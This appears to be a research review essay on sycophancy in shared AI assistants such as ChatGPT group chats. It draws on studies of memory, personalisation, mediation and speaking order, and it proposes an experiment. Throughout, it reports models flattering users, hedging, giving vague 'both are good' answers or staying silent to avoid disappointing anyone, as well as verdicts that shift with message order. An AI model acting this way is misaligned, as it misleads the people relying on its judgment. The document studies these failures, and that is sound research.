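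The product therefore had to pick an addressee even when two people had asked the same question. Strengthening a model's internal signals that it is addressing someone makes it more sycophantic. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the model was told whom it was answering. If it was, it could still have been somewhat inclined to please that person, as in a private chat.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to follow the conversation and stay quiet when a reply seemed unnecessary, though members could always call on it by name. Staying quiet is another way for an assistant to avoid disappointing anyone. If Daniel announced that his draft was clearly better, ChatGPT could say nothing. He might still take the silence as support, since people often read a neutral response as approval. A researcher who scored only the replies would miss this effect.

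Some models struggle to judge when to speak. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, generated 1,661 dialogues in which people from different cultures came to disagree, and asked six models to pick the one message at which a mediator should step in. The models were right between 11 and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six possible positions. They relied more on a message's place in the dialogue than on its content. Three open models exceeded 91% after further training on such dialogues, so models can learn this skill, at least for conflicts generated in the same way. The models tested without that training were also older than those behind ChatGPT's group chats, which may have done better.

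When someone added people to an existing private chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into the new group, which could have given that person an advantage. If Ruth had spent an hour complaining about Daniel before inviting him, the assistant would have started with her side of the story.

### What stored memories do to agreement

ChatGPT's group chats did not use anyone's personal memory (the information ChatGPT saves about a user from earlier conversations) or create new memories. OpenAI presented this as a privacy measure, but it could also have affected sycophancy.

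Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how knowing more about a user affects a model's sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending 90 each on average. The researchers then wrote ten requests for advice based on forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Five models answered each request with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile extracted from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

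The table gives the rate without background and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model had the history or the profile.

| Model | Sycophantic without background (%) | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | Not significant |
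| GPT 5.1 | 41 | Not significant | Not significant |

The largest effect Jain and colleagues report, "+45%", is an increase of 45 percentage points, not a relative increase of 45%. It is a coefficient from a linear regression in which each reply scores 0 or 1. It raises Gemini's rate of sycophantic replies from 30% to about 75%, or two and a half times the starting rate. The regression also included the students' gender and politics, and the coefficient strictly applies to students who were neither men nor liberals. The raw difference across all students could be somewhat larger or smaller, though neither trait had a significant effect.

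Surprisingly, a short profile influenced three of the models more than the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the information itself. Another possible reason is that a summary leaves out context. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions, and found that memory increased sycophancy in every condition. The paper attributed the errors mainly to the extraction step, which saved the user's mistaken belief but dropped the surrounding text that corrected it. A memory system might likewise record that Ruth finds Daniel unreliable but lose her later admission that she had been unfair to him.

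Personalisation doesn't affect every kind of sycophancy equally. On forum disputes, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that it increased emotional validation and hedging, but didn't make models accept the user's framing more often or change how they assigned responsibility. The discrepancy with the large effects on Gemini and Claude may be smaller than it looks, because a heavily hedged reply may never suggest that the user was wrong, and Jain and colleagues would count such a reply as sycophantic.

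The last row of the table is the most relevant to ChatGPT's group chats. OpenAI launched them on GPT-5.1 Auto, and GPT 5.1 was the only model for which neither history nor profile made a significant difference. Leaving memory out may therefore have done little to make ChatGPT's verdicts fairer. The comparison is imperfect, because Auto chose among several models and the study used its own profiles instead of ChatGPT's memory. In a similar product built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving memory out could have mattered a great deal.

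Memory can also slant an answer that gives no verdict. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain government policies and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own politics. The explanations shifted towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations, and the shift was roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A group's assistant without memory can still infer members' opinions from what they write, but only from messages the whole group can see.

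### Separating memory from company

When someone moved from a private ChatGPT conversation to a group chat, the assistant gained a second reader and lost its memories of the first. Suppose a model behaved as Gemini did and found no fault with Ruth 75% of the time in a private chat with memory, and 30% of the time without it. If the rate in a group was also 30%, Daniel's presence would seem to have cut flattery by more than half, but the loss of memory alone would explain the drop. Only a fall below 30% could be due to the group, and some of that might come from Daniel's account of events instead of his presence.

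The fair comparison is therefore between a group chat and a private chat that also has no memory. A researcher could also give the assistant both members' profiles, though no one seems to know what would happen then. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of some other person had little effect on agreement with the user, so the two profiles might not cancel out, and each reply might still lean towards the person who asked. This could become a practical problem in a future product, since OpenAI said at launch that it was exploring ways to let users decide whether ChatGPT used memory in groups.

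### Mediators with both parties in the conversation

People in a quarrel sometimes see why a shared assistant might help. A participant in *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples who had used AI after a conflict, warned that consulting AI separately leads to "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". Her partner's assistant had heard only his account and kept making the conflict worse.

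The most detailed experiment with a mediator is by Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o playing the buyer every time. The buyer believes that the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller believes that the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies.

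Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator without professional training, or no mediator. In the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need for an intervention from 1 to 10 after every message, and GPT-5 wrote one if the score was above 7. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, and the AI was instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

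On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after. It did not change significantly with a human mediator or no mediator. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not at all for fear (0.03). The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, they reached better combined outcomes with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

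Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more agreements. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

These results are hard to apply to sycophancy because a mediator's job is to find terms that both sides can accept. In one message, the AI asked whether the parties would accept either a return for a full refund or a partial refund with the buyer keeping the jersey. It did not say whether the buyer had misread the listing, which is reasonable for a mediator. But if Ruth and Daniel want to know whose draft is better, an assistant that took the same approach would suggest merging the two openings. That would be equivocation, because it would not answer their question.

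In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot that led them through a series of personal questions. The first version only asked the questions. The second also encouraged each partner to open up, with warmth, explanations and a choice of what to discuss. The third added prompts for the partners to acknowledge and support each other. The second and third versions both led people to disclose more, but only the third reliably got partners to support each other and made them feel closer.

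The couples were not in dispute, so the chatbot had no side to take. The result is still relevant to social sycophancy because it suggests that a shared assistant doesn't have to supply all the validation itself. If Ruth is hurt, the assistant can ask Daniel what he appreciates in her draft. She gets some comfort from a person whose opinion she cares about, and the assistant can still give its own verdict.

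### Seeming neutral and being neutral

Users and researchers can mean different things when they call a mediator neutral. They may mean that the parties report it to be neutral (perceived neutrality) or that its answers stay the same when the parties swap places (measured neutrality).

In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 university students worked through a scripted disagreement on Discord with an AI mediator called Spritz, then discussed the experience in a design workshop. They valued Spritz as a neutral party that organised a scattered discussion and brought different perspectives together. They also felt it softened the disagreement and made it easier to concede a point. But when they imagined more active versions that might advise a team or challenge its ideas, they saw that the mediator's neutrality would be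 open to question.

This is evidence only that a small group with nothing at stake perceived the AI as neutral. It also suggests that seeming fair can conflict with being useful. An assistant that tells Ruth and Daniel that both drafts are beautifully written may seem neutral to both. If it correctly says that Ruth's is better, Daniel may think it is biased. A developer who trained a group assistant for high fairness ratings could therefore end up rewarding vagueness.

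Hale and Gratch did not report how impartial the sellers thought the mediators were, and their outcomes don't measure neutrality either. When the two sides had more to gain from trading concessions, sellers did significantly better with an AI mediator than with a human one, while the buyer's improvement was smaller and not significant. This doesn't show that the AI favoured sellers, because Hale and Gratch did not test whether the two improvements differed. The sides also had different priorities, and only one was human.

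Measuring a mediator's neutrality would require replaying a dispute with the same arguments but with the parties' names exchanged, or with the buyer writing in the seller's style and the seller in the buyer's. A neutral mediator's proposals would depend on the arguments and on what each party wanted, not on who made the arguments. Christian and Mazor's experiment with the labels "my side" and "their side" ran this kind of test with a single user, and the models failed it badly. No comparable figures seem to exist for a mediator with two people present.

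### Who speaks first

The order in which people write in a shared conversation can influence an assistant's verdict, even without sycophancy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge legal disputes argued by other models, then presented the same cases with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Depending on the judge, the reversal changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model leaned towards the party they read first, while Claude Haiku and Mistral leaned towards the second.

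Some of these changes are probably random. A judge that decided by coin toss would change its verdict in about half of all trials, so a figure near 50% can result from either unreliability or a strong preference for one position. Either would be a problem for Ruth and Daniel. If the assistant tends to favour the first draft it reads, Ruth can gain an advantage by pasting hers in before Daniel does.

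Order doesn't always matter. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarise up to 1,000 public comments, and found that a comment's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. This may be because a summary can include everyone's views, while a judge has to pick a winner. Having so many comments may also dilute any advantage that a single position has.

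People also appear to be sensitive to order. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the idea that a judge is more likely to find the truth when two AI debaters attack each other's arguments. This idea resembles the claim about principals, since both rely on opposition to expose falsehoods. Language models wrote and screened debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 people judged them. The judges named the right culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

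The 22-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The accuser of the real culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two mysteries may have been easier. The main finding doesn't have this problem, because Liu and colleagues compared different versions of the same debates. Even with an opponent present, giving one side a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

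*When Order Matters* (2026) points out that when models take turns in a debate, changing who speaks first changes what everyone says afterwards, because each speaker responds to what came before. In a live conversation, if Ruth asks first and the assistant praises her draft, Daniel will argue against that praise, and the assistant will read its own earlier verdict along with his objection. If Daniel asks first, the conversation will be different, so a researcher can't isolate the effect of speaking order by rearranging the transcript, as they could with a fixed pair of arguments.

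In a controlled test with fixed messages, though, the effects of asking and of going first are easy to separate. In a hypothetical example, a model picks Ruth's draft 50% of the time when no names are given, averaged over both orders. When Ruth asks, it picks her draft 70% of the time if hers comes first and 54% if it comes second. The average is 62%, so asking adds 12 percentage points, and the draft's position adds or subtracts 8. A study that always put the user's draft first would report 20 points of sycophancy. If the model then leaned less toward the user in a group where Daniel happened to post first, researchers might attribute the improvement to the second principal when it came entirely from the order.

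### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of people an assistant serves while measuring its sycophancy. The closest is the audience test by Shapira and colleagues, which had only one user. Hiding the answer from that user barely changed factual sycophancy.

They also found that when a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, most models moved towards that answer nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. The content of the messages therefore has to stay fixed. Otherwise, if Daniel joins the chat and mentions that he has checked the publisher's guidelines, the verdict may change because of what he reports, not because he will read the reply.

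A direct test could use pairs of drafts for which the model's independent verdict is known. In one version, Ruth, alone with the assistant, pastes in both drafts along with what each author has said in favour of their own. In the other, Ruth and Daniel post the same words under their own names, and the assistant is told that both will read the reply. Both versions would use the same model, with no memory of either author, and each draft would come first half the time. The researcher would count how often the verdict differs from the independent one and in whose favour, and record vague answers and silences separately.

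The test should also cover what happens after the first reply, since the losing author will probably object. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) has a suitable design. It compares how a model responds when it receives two arguments at once with how it responds when a user raises one of them later, to challenge the answer the model has already given. With two users, Daniel could make the challenge while Ruth is still in the conversation to defend the original verdict.

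Such a study would not have to be large. If the assistant departed from its independent verdict in 30% of conversations with one user and 20% with two, about 290 independent conversations in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could send all the messages, because the model receives only text. Real pairs of co-authors would be needed to study whether the losing co-author accepts an honest verdict or keeps pressing until the assistant gives way.
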